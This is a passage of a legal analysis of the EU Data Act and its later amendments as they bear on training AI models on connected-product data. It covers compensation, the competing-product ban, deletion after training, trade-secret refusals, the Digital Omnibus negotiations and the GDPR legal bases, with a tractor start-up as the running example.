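Suppose it costs the maker €4 a year to prepare and transmit one tractor's records. A small start-up receiving records from 3,000 tractors would pay at most €12,000 a year. A large industrial company would pay that plus a margin, which may reflect the maker's investment in sensors and the volume and nature of the data. Under recital 47, the margin may be smaller if the maker collected the data for its own business, or if the recipient's use does not affect the maker's activities. A company that trains a model to compete with the maker's maintenance service can therefore expect to pay more than one that studies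 soil compaction.

Under Recital 46, the compensation is not payment for the data itself. But a margin that rises with the cost of collecting the data looks much like such a payment, so the distinction is weak for large recipients.

In the final law, a small firm loses the cost limit if it has a partner or linked enterprise that is not itself small or medium-sized. An AI start-up in which a large company has taken a substantial stake could therefore face the full price. If the parties can't agree, a certified dispute settlement body must decide within 90 days, but its decision binds them only if both accepted that in advance.

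### Does the competing-product ban reach a model?

The proposal's ban on competing products fairly clearly did not cover AI models. Article 6(2)(e) applied the ban to third parties, but Article 2(2) defined a product as "a tangible, movable item", and a file of model weights is not tangible. A third party could therefore train a model on a manufacturer's data and sell it in direct competition with the manufacturer's software without breaching the ban.

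The final law drops the adjectives "tangible" and "movable" from the proposal's definition of a product. Article 2(5) defines a connected product simply as "an item" that collects data on its use or environment and can communicate it. A manufacturer would have a weak argument that an app meets this description because it records how people use it and can transmit the records. The Act has a separate category for software, the related service, and recital 14 lists physical things such as vehicles, ships and machinery as connected products. Under recital 32, the Act does not prohibit using the data to develop a related service, because a ban would discourage innovation.

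Article 6(2)(e) of the final law bars third parties from developing "a product" that competes with the connected product. Although this wording could include software if read alone, it probably means only connected products, because Article 11(3)(b) refers to the same ban as one on developing "a competing connected product" and recital 39 uses the same term.

Manufacturers have reason to be unhappy with this. Much of a modern robot arm's value comes from its control software, and a competitor may train control software on the arm's recorded movements and sell it to the arm's owners. The ban therefore protects investment in hardware better than investment in software. Extending it to competing software, however, would exclude the repair and analytics firms that the Commission set out to help, because they sell mostly software and advice.

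A model built into a rival machine is a harder case, because the developer used the data to make only one component of the machine. If the ban covered only direct use of the records, any company could evade it by training a model, deleting the records and installing the model in its own tractor. The ban is therefore better read as covering such indirect use. But it should not cover every machine that can run the model, because then a farmer with two brands of tractor could not use one maintenance app for both. The most sensible test is probably whether the rival sells the model as part of its machine or the customer obtains it separately as a service.

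The limit also applies only if the two machines compete. Under Recital 32, they compete if users regard them as interchangeable, given their characteristics, price and intended use. The recital refers to the way EU competition law defines markets. A driving model trained on footage from one maker's family cars could not go into another maker's family car, but it could go into a warehouse truck.

### The tractor example, from first request to withdrawal

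A start-up wants to predict hydraulic pump failures a week ahead. It persuades 3,000 farmers who own tractors from the same maker to ask the maker to send their readings to the start-up. The start-up agrees terms with the maker, including measures to protect any trade secrets. Each farmer also supplies repair invoices, because the access right does not cover the workshop's record of what broke.

The agreement with the farmers should state that the start-up may use the data both to warn each farmer about their own tractor and to train a general model that it will offer to others. If the agreement mentions only the warnings, the start-up may analyse each farmer's readings for that farmer but has no clear right to combine them into a training set.

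With both purposes agreed, the start-up trains its model and sells warnings by subscription. The maker offers a similar service and loses some customers to the start-up. This is lawful, and recital 30 expressly provides for users giving data to firms that compete with the data holder's after-sale services.

A rival tractor maker then approaches the start-up. What it may have depends on the form of the deal.

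| What the rival wants | Likely position under the final law |
|---|---|
| Warnings for its customers, as a separate subscription | Allowed, because a service is not a connected product |
| The 3,000 tractors' records, to design a better pump | Forbidden by Article 6(2)(e), even if the farmers agree |
| The start-up's help in adapting the model to a new tractor, using the records | Probably forbidden, because the start-up would itself be using the data to develop a competing machine |
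| A licence to install the finished model in new tractors | Doubtful, and probably forbidden if the rival sells it as a built-in feature |
| A new model trained only on the rival's own tractors | Allowed with the agreement of the rival's customers, because the start-up reuses its code and not the first maker's data |

The licence is the deal most likely to cause a dispute. The start-up could argue that it is handing over model weights, which are not "the data it receives", and that it developed the model for farmers long before the rival appeared. The first maker would answer that its customers' data is helping to sell a competing tractor. A cautious start-up would offer the rival the model trained on data from the rival's own tractors, so it would need to track which records went into each model.

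A year later, one of the farmers withdraws. Under recital 38, stopping a third party's access should be as easy as allowing it, so the start-up stops receiving new readings. Whether it must also delete the old ones depends on the agreed purpose. It must delete any readings it kept only to provide warnings about that farmer's tractor, because those warnings have ended. It can argue that it still needs the others for the general model, which it will retrain many times. A farmer who wants all the readings deleted should negotiate an end date for both purposes.

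The proposal required the third party to delete the data once it was no longer necessary for the agreed purpose, with no exceptions. Article 6(1) of the final law lets the parties agree otherwise for non-personal data. A start-up will naturally put such a clause in its standard terms, so the change helps developers more than farmers.

### What deletion means for a trained model

After training, the start-up still has the original readings from the farmer's tractor and their backups. It probably also has a table of values calculated from the readings, such as the average pressure in each hour, with a row for each tractor. The model's weights also reflect the readings, but only slightly, because the model was trained on the records of all 3,000 tractors.

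Article 6(1) requires the start-up to erase "the data" that it received. That clearly covers the original readings and the backups, and probably the calculated table, which preserves the same history in condensed form. It doesn't seem to cover the model's weights, because nobody can identify which parameters came from one tractor or reconstruct its readings from the weights, and the start-up trained the model while it had permission.

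An exception is a model that makes predictions by comparing each new reading with the most similar examples it has stored. Such a model contains the data, so the start-up would have to remove the farmer's examples. The same reasoning applies to a neural network that has memorised a record well enough to reproduce it.

Withdrawal barely affects the start-up if it erases the files but keeps everything it learned from them, so the user has little real control. However, the farmer agreed to the training and received a service in return, and a right to undo every past use would make it risky to train on any user's data. Personal data is a separate matter because the GDPR has its own right to erasure.

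Farmers and developers can agree on more than the Act requires. The only certain way to remove a tractor's influence is to retrain the model without its records. Retraining a small model of pump failures might take an afternoon, but retraining a large driving model would be very expensive. The start-up could reduce the cost by dividing the 3,000 tractors into twenty groups of 150, training a separate model on each group and averaging the predictions. When a farmer left, it would retrain only one of the twenty models. But each model would be trained on very few breakdowns, so its predictions would be worse.

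### Could Article 11 shut down a model?

Article 11, on unlawful use, goes much further than the duty to erase. It applies, among other cases, when a third party has lied to obtain the data, used it for unauthorised purposes or disclosed it unlawfully. The final law expressly includes developing a competing connected product among the unauthorised purposes. The offender must then erase the data and all copies on request. Under Article 11(2)(b) it must also stop producing, offering or using any goods, services or derivative data based on "knowledge obtained through such data".

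Those words appear to cover a trained model. What a model learns in training is, in ordinary language, knowledge obtained through data, and the start-up's subscription is a service that depends on that knowledge. The weights might also count as derivative data, because a program calculated them from the readings. If the start-up had trained on the readings without the farmers' agreement to that purpose, the maker could therefore demand that it take the model out of service. The duty to destroy applies only to infringing "goods", a poor description of a file of weights, so the start-up could perhaps keep the file but not use it.

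The proposal and the final law differ on when this remedy is available. Under Article 11(3) of the proposal, it was available only if the use had caused the data holder significant harm and the measure was not disproportionate to the data holder's interests. Article 11(2)(b) of the final law joins its conditions with "or". Read literally, it allows the remedy where there is a serious risk of significant harm, even if none has happened yet, or where the remedy would not be disproportionate. The legislators may not have meant to go so far, but as written the final law exposes a developer more than the proposal did.

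Proportionality should still help a developer whose breach was small. If the start-up obtained the records of 5 tractors by deception and those of the other 2,995 properly, closing the whole service would be extreme, because retraining without the 5 would fix the problem. Closure would be easier to justify if most of the training records had been obtained unlawfully. The developer is in a much better position if it can show which records it used and with whose permission.

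The remedy may not reach a company that has already bought the model. Article 11(2) binds third parties and data recipients, and Article 11(4) extends the remedy to users who break certain rules and to anyone who gets the data from a user through an infringement. A rival that received only the model's weights from the start-up does not clearly belong to any of these groups. The maker could force the start-up to stop licensing the model, but would have to rely on other law, such as trade secret law, to have it removed from the rival's tractors.

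Article 11 also does not apply to the manufacturer's own misuse. A start-up that trains a model without permission may have to withdraw it. A manufacturer that trains on a second-hand buyer's readings without a contract faces a complaint to the national authority and a possible penalty, but no article of the Data Act specifically requires it to give up the model. The manufacturer also has no duty like the third party's under Article 6(1) to erase non-personal data when the purpose ends. The rules on what happens after training are therefore stricter for the start-up, although the law set out to reduce manufacturers' control over data.

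## Trade secrets and database rights as grounds for withholding data

The rules on what a start-up may do with a tractor's readings matter only if the manufacturer hands the readings over. A manufacturer that wants to withhold them can argue that they belong to a database it paid to build, which EU law protects against copying, or that they reveal a trade secret. The Commission's 2022 proposal ruled out the database argument, and so does the final law. But manufacturers obtained a limited power to refuse on trade secret grounds in 2023, and they have been trying to widen it in the negotiations on the Digital Omnibus.

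### What the database right protects

Directive 96/9/EC of 1996 gives a database right to anyone who invests substantially in obtaining, verifying or presenting the contents of a database. The right lasts fifteen years and lets the owner stop others from extracting or re-using all or a substantial part of the contents. Copyright can also cover a database, but only if the selection or arrangement of the contents is creative. The database right depends on investment of money and effort instead, so it can protect a plain list of addresses.

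Training a model on a database normally means copying most of it, which counts as extraction under the database right. Since 2019 an exception in EU copyright law has let people with lawful access copy databases for automated analysis, but outside scientific research the owner can opt out by reserving its rights. A manufacturer with a database right in its sensor records could therefore have used that right to resist requests for them.

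Four judgments of the EU's Court of Justice on 9 November 2004, all about sports data, made it doubtful that manufacturers had such a right. In the best known, *British Horseracing Board v William Hill*, the governing body of British racing spent about £4 million a year on a database of horses, jockeys and races, and a bookmaker used its lists of runners to take bets online. The Court held that only investment in finding and collecting existing materials counts towards the right, not investment in creating them. The racing body had drawn up the lists of runners itself, so that work gave it no claim against the bookmaker.

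A tractor's temperature record is hard to classify as either collected or created data. On one view, the engine was at 92 degrees whether or not anyone measured it, so the sensor collects an existing fact and the maker's spending on sensors and servers counts towards a database right. On the other, the data did not exist until the sensor produced it, so the maker created the record as a by-product of building tractors. In 2010 Germany's Federal Court of Justice took a view similar to the first about lorry journeys recorded by a motorway toll system. A manufacturer could at least have threatened to sue, and a start-up with little money might have given up.

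### How Article 35 removed the doubt

Article 35 of the proposal provided that the database right does not apply to databases containing data from the use of a product or related service. Recital 84 presented this as a clarification, on the ground that such databases would not qualify for protection anyway.

Article 43 of the final law refers to the data instead of the database. The database right does not apply when data comes from a connected product or related service within the Act's scope. Recital 112 adds that the right can still protect databases containing data outside that scope.

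The new wording matters for mixed databases. Suppose a car maker stores raw camera images, which users can request, together with the boxes its annotators drew around cyclists, which users cannot request. Under the proposal, the whole database arguably lost its protection because some of its contents came from a sensor. Under the final law, the maker cannot use the database right to withhold the images, but it can probably still enforce that right against someone who copies the annotations.

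Read literally, Article 43 also denies the database right to newcomers that collect data from users. A start-up that persuades 3,000 farmers to share their readings has sought out and collected existing materials, which is the kind of investment the database right protects under the 2004 judgments. But Article 43 makes no exception for recipients, so if a competitor copied the training set, the start-up would have to rely on contracts and trade secret law.

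### Sharing with safeguards in the proposal

Directive (EU) 2016/943 defines a trade secret as information that is not generally known among people who deal with that kind of information, has commercial value because it is secret, and is protected by reasonable steps to keep it secret. Companies do not register trade secrets, so nobody checks a claim until someone disputes it.

In its proposal, the Commission chose not to exempt trade secrets from the access right. Article 4(3) required the maker to disclose them to the user as long as the parties took all the measures necessary to keep them confidential. Article 5(8) was a little stricter about third parties, to whom the maker had to disclose a secret only as far as strictly necessary for the purpose they had agreed with the user. The maker's agreement with the third party also had to identify the secret and the protective measures.

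For example, the tractor maker might tell the start-up that the readings showing how far a hydraulic valve opens are a trade secret. The two could agree that the start-up will encrypt the readings, give access only to named engineers and publish nothing that would let others reconstruct them.

The proposal did not settle what would happen if the maker and the start-up failed to agree. The maker had to disclose secrets only if the necessary measures were in place, so it could argue that none of the measures on offer were good enough. The start-up could answer that the proposal gave the maker no right to refuse. Manufacturers disliked this uncertainty, but their more basic objection was that confidentiality terms cannot protect a secret that a competitor can calculate from the data.

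### How readings can reveal a design

Suppose the tractor's software controls hydraulic pressure by opening the valve, and the maker has spent years tuning the rule that links the two. The readings show that the valve is 20% open at 190 bar and 10% open at 195 bar. If the rule is linear, a competitor can use these two readings to work out both the target pressure and the strength of the response, although the maker sent neither. The valve is closed at 200 bar and opens by 2 percentage points for every bar the pressure falls below that.

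A real rule would also depend on temperature, load and engine speed, and would be too complex to work out by hand. But a competitor could copy it without understanding it, by training a neural network on millions of readings to predict the valve opening from the other measurements and installing the network in its own tractor. The exclusion of derived data does not prevent this, because the competitor would do the deriving itself.

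This would breach the ban on using the data to develop a competing product, but the breach would be hard to prove. The competitor could say it trained the network on data from its own tests, and the network's weights do not list the records used in training. Even if the maker won in court, it could not make the information secret again.

Manufacturers based most of their argument on this last step. In *Safeguarding Europe’s economic competitiveness in the Data Act’s final stretch* (2023), the trade association DIGITALEUROPE, whose members include Google and Bayer, argued that harm can be irreversible once a company has shared its data. The association welcomed tougher liability for misuse but also wanted protection before any data left the company. It proposed letting the data holder reject a request if it gave transparent reasons, which the user could then challenge.

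The argument is strong for control data like the valve readings and weak for much of the rest. Engine temperatures and fault codes reveal little about a design, and the farmer can see some of them on the dashboard. The 2016 directive also lets anyone who lawfully has a product study and test it, so a competitor can buy a tractor, fit its own sensors and learn the valve rule. It cannot buy ten years of records from thousands of farms, but those records are valuable largely because they show how parts wear out in use, which independent repairers need to know.

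Makers might also misuse a broad power to refuse, because the company judging whether data is too sensitive to share is often the one that would lose repair business by sharing it. It would be tempted to refuse whenever the recipient was a competitor, and the customer would have to contest each refusal without having seen the data. A start-up that needs records from 3,000 farmers might have to fight the same dispute many times. The access right would then only let customers negotiate for data, which they could already do before the Act. In May 2023, the Commission told Euronews that companies should not use trade secrets as "an excuse for not sharing data", Fortune reported.

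### The campaign of 2023

The Commission was responding to a letter its president, Ursula von der Leyen, had received that month. The signatories included Siemens head Roland Busch, SAP head Christian Klein and representatives of DIGITALEUROPE. They urged the Commission to "pause and rethink" the law and wanted companies to be able to refuse data requests that put trade secrets, cybersecurity, health or safety at risk. The companies had rather different complaints, since SAP sells business software, not machines, and Klein's own comment at the time was about cloud contracts. Supporters of the law countered that it could release large amounts of industrial data for training AI models.

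The Council's negotiating position already included a power to refuse to share data before the letter. In June, DIGITALEUROPE complained that the Council had made this power too narrow. A data holder could refuse only in exceptional circumstances and would have to prove that it was "highly likely to suffer serious damage", a threshold that the association thought companies could not meet in practice.

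DIGITALEUROPE was more worried by a compromise discussed in the trilogues, which would have let data holders refuse to share data only when it would go to a country outside the EU with inadequate protection. It objected that unfair competition can also come from inside the EU, and that the danger depends more on what the recipient does with the data than on the legal system of the recipient's country. It also feared that the compromise would create a second system for assessing protection in foreign countries, alongside the one in the GDPR.

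The negotiators settled the text on 27 June 2023, eleven days after the association published its paper. The Council of the EU's *Analysis of the final compromise text in view to agreement* (2023) describes the result as "a fine balance". The negotiators kept the high threshold but added the word "economic" before "damage". They dropped the restriction to foreign recipients and made the enforceability of trade secrets abroad one factor among several.

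Manufacturers had mixed success on other points. The signatories complained about the "breakneck speed" of the talks, although the Council presidency held 23 technical meetings with Parliament in about three months. DIGITALEUROPE asked for at least 36 months to prepare, and the final law gave companies 20, up from 12 in the proposal. The law also lets users and data holders agree to restrict access where sharing could seriously harm people's health, safety or security. But DIGITALEUROPE failed to keep the proposal's narrow definition of a product.

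### The power to refuse in the final law

The final law sets out three stages, in Article 4(6) to (8) for user requests and Article 5(9) to (11) for sharing with third parties.

- **Safeguards:** The data holder identifies which data contains trade secrets and agrees proportionate protective measures with the recipient, such as confidentiality agreements and strict access protocols.
- **Withholding or suspension:** If they cannot agree, or the recipient does not apply the measures, the data holder may hold back the data it has identified as trade secrets.
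- **Refusal:** In exceptional circumstances, the data holder may refuse a request for specific data, case by case, if it can show that it is highly likely to suffer serious economic damage despite the safeguards.

At the second and third stages, the data holder must give its reasons in writing and notify the national authority that enforces the Act. The recipient can complain to that authority, go to a dispute settlement body if the data holder agrees, or sue. Under Recital 31, serious economic damage means serious and irreparable losses, so losing some repair contracts would be unlikely to qualify.

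Only a data holder that owns the trade secret can refuse to share the data. If the valve rule is a trade secret of the hydraulic system's supplier, the tractor maker can insist on safeguards but cannot refuse on the supplier's behalf.

These rules are workable for the start-up but have some weak points. The maker can withhold only the specific data it has grounds to protect, so a good case for protecting the valve readings does not justify withholding temperatures and fault codes. But while the complaint is pending, the start-up gets none of the disputed data, and the maker may delete older records under a reasonable retention policy.

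The law also lists the "uniqueness and novelty" of the product among the facts that can support a refusal. This is reasonable, because a new design has more secrets to lose, but it means that refusals will tend to involve data from the newest machines. The start-up could end up training its model mostly on data from older tractors and selling it to farmers who are buying new ones.

The parties also have to decide how confidentiality applies to the model. If a network can reproduce the valve rule, anyone who can query it often enough can learn the secret, even if the readings never leave the start-up's servers. The maker could reasonably ask the start-up to limit access to such a model or to train it on the maker's own servers. Training there would let the maker watch a competitor at work, so an authority might find that condition disproportionate.

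### The Commission's ground for foreign recipients

In November 2025 the Commission returned to the issue of foreign recipients in its Digital Omnibus proposal. Osborne Clarke's *Changes made in the Data Act proposed by European Commission* (2025), a marked-up copy of the Act, shows that the proposal left the definition of a trade secret unchanged but added a second ground for refusing to share data to Articles 4(8) and 5(11). A data holder could refuse if disclosure posed a high risk that certain companies would unlawfully acquire, use or disclose the secret. These are non-EU companies subject to the jurisdiction of countries with weaker or non-equivalent protection, and businesses in the EU under their direct or indirect control.

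Unlike the compromise that DIGITALEUROPE opposed in 2023, the new ground adds to the existing one instead of replacing it. It is also easier to satisfy in one respect, because it requires a high risk of unlawful use but no particular amount of harm, whereas the 2023 ground requires likely serious economic damage.

The Council of the EU's *Mandate for negotiations with the European Parliament* (2026), a draft of 22 June that builds on the Commission's text, explains in its recitals how a data holder would apply this ground for refusal. The data holder need not study the foreign country's law in full. It may point to poor enforcement, past infringements, political influence or legal duties to disclose information that conflict with EU law, and it may refuse even where the foreign law is good as written. It should not automatically refuse every company from a given country.

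The broad definition of control includes decisive influence through financial participation or a contract, even without majority ownership. The data holder should make its best efforts to find out who controls the recipient, for instance by searching public registers or asking.

The maker could invoke this ground against several kinds of AI start-up. One with a Chinese parent company would be an obvious target. One with an American investor that can veto its strategy might count as foreign-controlled, but the maker would then have to show that US protection is weaker or poorly enforced, which would be difficult for trade secrets in general. If a start-up has only European owners but trains its models on servers rented from a foreign cloud company, the maker could argue that this also exposes the readings, though encryption and a suitable contract should usually be enough to answer that objection.

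The concern behind the proposal is sensible, since an EU judgment may be worthless if a company in a country with unreliable courts misuses the valve readings. But the maker can already raise this under the existing ground, and a test based on ownership will also catch recipients that have done nothing wrong. In its position paper *Improvements needed on the Data Acquis-related parts of the Digital Omnibus* (2026), EDRi, a European network of digital rights groups, objects to how the Commission presents this part of the package. EDRi argues that it is more than a technical simplification, and that the changes to data governance are as serious as those to the GDPR but have received far less scrutiny.

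### The split among member states

By June 2026 trade secrets were among the main unresolved issues in the Council. The Council of the EU's *Guidance for further work* (2026), a note of 1 June to the member states' ambassadors, says that the 2023 law struck a balance between protecting secrets and supplying enough good data for AI, research and innovation. Some governments now wanted more grounds for withholding data, thought the required proof too burdensome, and wanted to drop the automatic notice to the national authority. The Cypriot presidency asked the ambassadors whether its text still kept the balance.

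Agence Europe's *Trade secrets, rules on cookies and reporting of cyber incidents* names Germany, Portugal, Italy, Austria, Spain and France as the governments that wanted stronger protection. After the ambassadors met on 8 June, the presidency eased the conditions for refusal, according to the Council of the EU's *Omnibus VII (Digital)* (2026). The presidency rejected a wider set of German proposals that arrived two days after the meeting, because many would have reopened the substance of the Data Act.

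Czechia objected that the new text made the exceptions "widely applicable" and undermined the main principles of the Act. In its comments in the Council of the EU's *Omnibus VII (Digital rules)* (2026), it named the Netherlands, Belgium, Malta and Greece as sharing its preference for the 29 May version.

The Council can pass such a text only with the votes of 55% of member states representing 65% of the EU's population, and four states with more than 35% of the population can block it. The six governments represent about 62% of the population, so they could block any text they opposed, while Czechia and its four allies, with about 12%, could not.

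Germany called the refusal power a "handbrake mechanism" and wanted it strengthened. In the same comments, it asked for better access to data for developing, training and testing AI. The AI request concerns the manufacturer's own need for a contract with the user (Article 4(13)), so it is consistent with a stronger refusal power, even though that power would leave other developers with less data. Together, the changes would leave manufacturers freer to train on the readings and better able to keep them from competitors.

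The June draft kept both grounds for refusal and deleted the words "In exceptional circumstances" from the start of each rule. The deletion loosens the limits on refusal less than it seems to, because the data holder must still prove its case for specific data, give written reasons and notify the authority. Recital 14 also still describes refusals as exceptional, so a court would have to decide whether the recital or the deletion mattered more. The draft would have the Commission issue guidelines on how to assess serious economic damage.

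Neither side was satisfied. The presidency withdrew the draft from the ambassadors' meeting on 26 June because too few governments supported it, according to *EU 'Digital Omnibus' talks delayed after latest draft lacks member-state support* (Tar, 2026). Ireland then took over the negotiations.

### The demand to exclude trade secrets

A joint statement by business associations, published in June 2026 by SPCR (2026), the Czech industry confederation, called for trade secrets to be excluded from the Data Act altogether, for sharing inside the EU as well as with foreign companies. The signatories acknowledged that the Council's draft improved on the Commission's proposal, but objected that companies would still have to prove economic harm case by case, which they considered uncertain and burdensome. The Czech government, meanwhile, was arguing that the same draft already went too far in protecting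 trade secrets.

An exclusion for trade secrets would be simpler for manufacturers. At present, secrecy is a reason to negotiate safeguards, and the manufacturer holding the data has to show why they are not enough. With an exclusion, it would only have to claim that the data was secret. The user could dispute the claim, but without seeing the data, and the manufacturer would have no duty to try encryption or a confidentiality agreement first. The definition of a trade secret is broad enough that a manufacturer could plausibly apply it to large collections of readings, even if no single reading was sensitive.

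A draft opinion from the European Parliament (2026), prepared in June for its legal affairs committee, takes the opposite approach. It would keep refusal as a last resort, after the parties had tried proportionate technical, organisational and contractual safeguards, and it warns against broad precautionary refusals that could undermine the access right. A draft opinion does not bind Parliament, but it suggests what the Council may face in the trilogues.

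Austria complained in October that the compromise under discussion still lacked clear rules for requests involving trade secrets, and that future Commission guidelines would not give enough legal certainty, APA-OTS reported. On 21 October the Council adopted its position, which White identifies as document 14756/26. The three states that voted against it represent about 21% of the EU's population, too little to block it. The late strengthening of trade-secret protection that Rijo reported moved the text toward the manufacturers' position but probably stopped short of the full exclusion, since Swedish business was still asking for more in December.

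### What each version means for a model developer

The table compares two start-ups that want sensor data to train a model, one with European owners and one controlled by a company in a country with weak trade secret protection.

| Version | When the maker may refuse | European-owned start-up | Foreign-controlled start-up |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 proposal | No express power to refuse, but confidentiality measures must be in place | Gets the data if the parties agree on measures | Same |
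| 2023 law, in force now | Serious economic damage is highly likely despite safeguards | Gets most data, but may lose sensitive readings from new machines | Similar, though weak enforcement abroad supports a refusal |
| Commission's Omnibus proposal | Also where there is a high risk of a leak to companies under weaker legal protection | Little change, unless its owners or suppliers expose the data abroad | The maker can refuse without showing serious damage |
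| Council's June 2026 draft | Same two grounds, without the words "In exceptional circumstances" | Somewhat more refusals, each with written reasons | Refusals become easier to defend |
| Council's position of October 2026 | Stronger protection than in the text that failed on 7 October | More exposed to refusals than under the 2023 law | Probably the same or worse |
| Full exclusion, as business associations want | Whenever the data is a trade secret | Gets only data that the maker does not claim as secret, or has to win a dispute | Same |

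How much the differences matter depends on the model. A developer that wants to predict pump failures can probably manage with pressures, temperatures and fault codes if the maker objects to sharing the valve readings. Because pressure alone does not reveal the valve rule, such a developer should be able to get most of what it needs under every version except the full exclusion, at least if it has European owners.

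A developer that wants to control a tractor or a robot arm, however, cannot drop the disputed readings, because its model has to learn from them how the machine responds to each condition. Those readings also expose the maker's control software, so the maker's case for refusing to share them is strongest here. The developer could instead use several makers' machines and accept whatever data each is willing to share, or buy machines and record the data itself, which is lawful but slow and expensive.

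## Personal data and the legal basis for training

A manufacturer with no trade secret to protect may still have to withhold data, because readings from cars, watches and thermostats are often about people. The GDPR covers any information about a person who can be identified, directly or with the help of other records, and lets a company process it only on one of six legal bases. The three that matter for training are the person's consent, the performance of a contract with that person, and legitimate interest, which applies only if the person's rights do not outweigh the company's interest. The Data Act opens access to data but does not add another legal basis for processing it.

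### Access without permission to process

Under recital 7 of the Commission's proposal, nobody may apply the Data Act in a way that reduces the protection of personal data. Under recital 24, the Act creates no legal basis for giving personal data to a user who is not the data subject (the person the data is about). In that case, Articles 4(5) and 5(6) (now 4(12) and 5(7)) allow the data holder to release personal data to the user or a third party only if a valid legal basis exists. Sensitive data, such as health data, must also meet the stricter conditions of Article 9 of the GDPR.

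A woman who owns a car and is its only driver is both the user and the data subject, so the manufacturer has to give her the records of her steering, braking and position. If she sends them to a company that trains driving models, that company needs its own legal basis, and her consent to the training is the simplest one. Her camera clips are more difficult because they show pedestrians and number plates, and she can't consent for strangers. Recital 7 of the final law suggests that the manufacturer anonymise such data or send only the part that concerns the user. Blurred faces are good enough for a model that detects pedestrians, but less so for one that predicts from a person's glance whether they are about to cross.

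A rental company with 2,000 cars is also a user, because it owns them. Suppose it wants to train one model to forecast brake wear and another to predict which customers will crash. Even the brake readings are personal data for the company, because its booking records show who had each car on each day. Under recital 30, the company is a controller, the GDPR's term for whoever decides why and how to process personal data. It therefore needs its own legal basis and must inform its customers.

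Customers must give consent freely, so the company can hardly make it a condition of renting a car. The rental contract covers only the processing that the rental requires, which does not include training a general model. That leaves legitimate interest, which is plausible for predicting brake wear and much weaker for predicting crashes. The proposal gave legitimate interest as an example of a suitable basis. Recital 34 of the final law replaces it with performance of a contract, though the list still only gives examples.

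The manufacturer then has to judge whether the rental company's legal basis is valid. If it releases the data without a valid basis, it risks a GDPR fine of up to 4% of its worldwide turnover, and if it refuses without good reason, it breaches the Data Act. A manufacturer that also sells fleet software will probably worry more about the fine. Anonymising the readings would avoid the problem but make the wear model much worse, because the model has to follow each car until its brake pads fail. The rental company could match a record that follows one car with its bookings and so identify the renter.

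The ePrivacy Directive of 2002 also requires the consent of the subscriber or user before anyone reads data from terminal equipment, such as a phone, unless the reading is strictly necessary for a service that person has asked for. Recital 32 of the proposal treats a connected product as terminal equipment if it connects to a public network. Parliament and the Council added a reference to this rule in Articles 4(12) and 5(7). Legitimate interest alone therefore does not entitle a company to extract data from a car.

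### The access right and GDPR portability

Article 20 of the GDPR already lets people obtain a copy of their personal data and move it to another company. Recital 31 of the proposal compares this right with the one the proposal would create, and the final law keeps both.

| | GDPR Article 20 | Data Act access right |
|---|---|---|
| Who can use it | The data subject | The user, including a company |
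| Which data | Personal data the data subject "provided" | Personal and non-personal data from a connected product or related service |
| Basis on which the company holds the data | Consent or contract only | Any |
| Direct transfer to another company | Only where technically feasible | Manufacturer must make it feasible |
| Timing | A copy, normally within a month | Continuous and in real time, where applicable |
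| Gatekeeper as recipient | Allowed | Excluded |

It was unclear whether the word "provided" in Article 20 of the GDPR covered sensor data. A driver provides her name when she opens an account, but it is less obvious that she provides data on how hard she presses the brake. In 2017, the data protection authorities interpreted the word broadly, and their guidelines included a heartbeat recorded by a wearable device. The question does not arise under the Data Act, which also covers passively observed data (Recital 31).

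If a manufacturer records near-misses on the basis of its legitimate interest in safety, the driver can't port the data under Article 20 of the GDPR but can request it under the Data Act. Article 20 therefore covers less data as companies rely more on legitimate interest.

A developer who wants a steady feed of data from many machines will prefer the Data Act. The right to data portability in Article 20 of the GDPR suits one-off donations, and it covers online services unrelated to a connected product. Someone can use it to give ten years of posts or chat messages to a university's language model, whereas the Data Act excludes that kind of content.

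### The authorities' opinion of 2022

In May 2022, the European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which brings together the national data protection authorities, and the European Data Protection Supervisor, which oversees data protection in the EU institutions, issued a joint opinion on the proposal. They welcomed the aim of leaving data protection law intact but doubted that the text achieved it. One of their main concerns was that the proposal gave companies, as well as data subjects, a right of access to device data, which can reveal a great deal about a person's private life.

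The European Data Protection Board and the European Data Protection Supervisor asked for an explicit rule that data protection law prevails in a conflict, and Article 1(5) of the final law contains one. They also wanted limits on what anyone other than the data subject could do with the data, for example in direct marketing, employee monitoring, credit scoring and setting insurance premiums. The legislators did not adopt such a list. Article 6(2)(b) forbids third parties to use the data for profiling, meaning the automated evaluation of people, unless the service the user requested requires it. But a car rental company is a user, not a third party, so only the GDPR restricts it from giving every customer a crash-risk score.

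### How the weighing works

The EDPB's *Guidelines 03/2026 on web scraping in the context of generative AI* (2026), a consultation draft from July, sets out three conditions for relying on legitimate interest. The company or a third party must pursue a legitimate interest, the processing must be necessary for it, and the interests and rights of the people concerned must not override it. Safeguards such as excluding certain categories of data or certain websites count in the last step, known as the balancing test.

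For the brake model, the company's legitimate interest is cheaper and safer maintenance. It needs a record of each car but not its customers' names or routes, so it can remove both before training. Few customers would be surprised or harmed. The company also has a legitimate interest in the crash model, since accidents cost money. But that model needs detailed records of how individuals drive, and it may lead the company to charge them more or turn them away. The company would probably fail the balancing test unless it offered customers a real choice and limited how it used the scores.

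Osborne Clarke's *Digital Regulation* notes that companies often find legitimate interest difficult to rely on for AI, even though authorities accept AI development as a legitimate interest. The balancing test is uncertain because the company makes the first assessment itself and learns only later whether an authority or court agrees.

### The Cologne ruling on Meta

The Higher Regional Court of Cologne made this assessment in a ruling of 23 May 2025. Meta had announced that from 27 May it would train its AI on the public posts of adult Facebook and Instagram users in the EU. The consumer association of North Rhine-Westphalia applied for an urgent injunction, and the court refused it.

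The judges accepted training as a legitimate purpose and found no equally effective milder means, since training needs very large amounts of data that nobody can reliably anonymise in full. In weighing the interests, they acknowledged that the posts would include sensitive data and data about minors and people who had never joined either service. But Meta would use only posts that search engines could also find, and it had removed direct identifiers such as names and email addresses. It had also announced its plans in 2024 and let users exclude their posts by making them private or by objecting. The court concluded that Meta's interest prevailed.

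The consumer association also relied on the DMA, which forbids a gatekeeper to combine a person's data from different platform services without consent. Meta planned to put Facebook and Instagram posts into one training set. The court did not regard this as combining, because Meta would not link any individual user's data across the two services. It admitted that there was no case law on the point, and that it had been unable to consult the European Commission, as the DMA envisages, because the proceedings were urgent.

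This preliminary assessment binds only the parties. The reasoning on safeguards is convincing for users who read the notice in time, but weaker for people who appear in a friend's post, because they may never have received a notice and have no setting to change.

The ruling is also less helpful to companies that want to train on sensor data, because its argument relied heavily on the posts being public, and drivers' braking records are not. A rental company would have to rely on its safeguards and on a purpose its customers could expect. It does have one advantage over Meta, because it knows how to contact every customer and can give each of them a chance to object before training starts.

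### The Digital Omnibus clause

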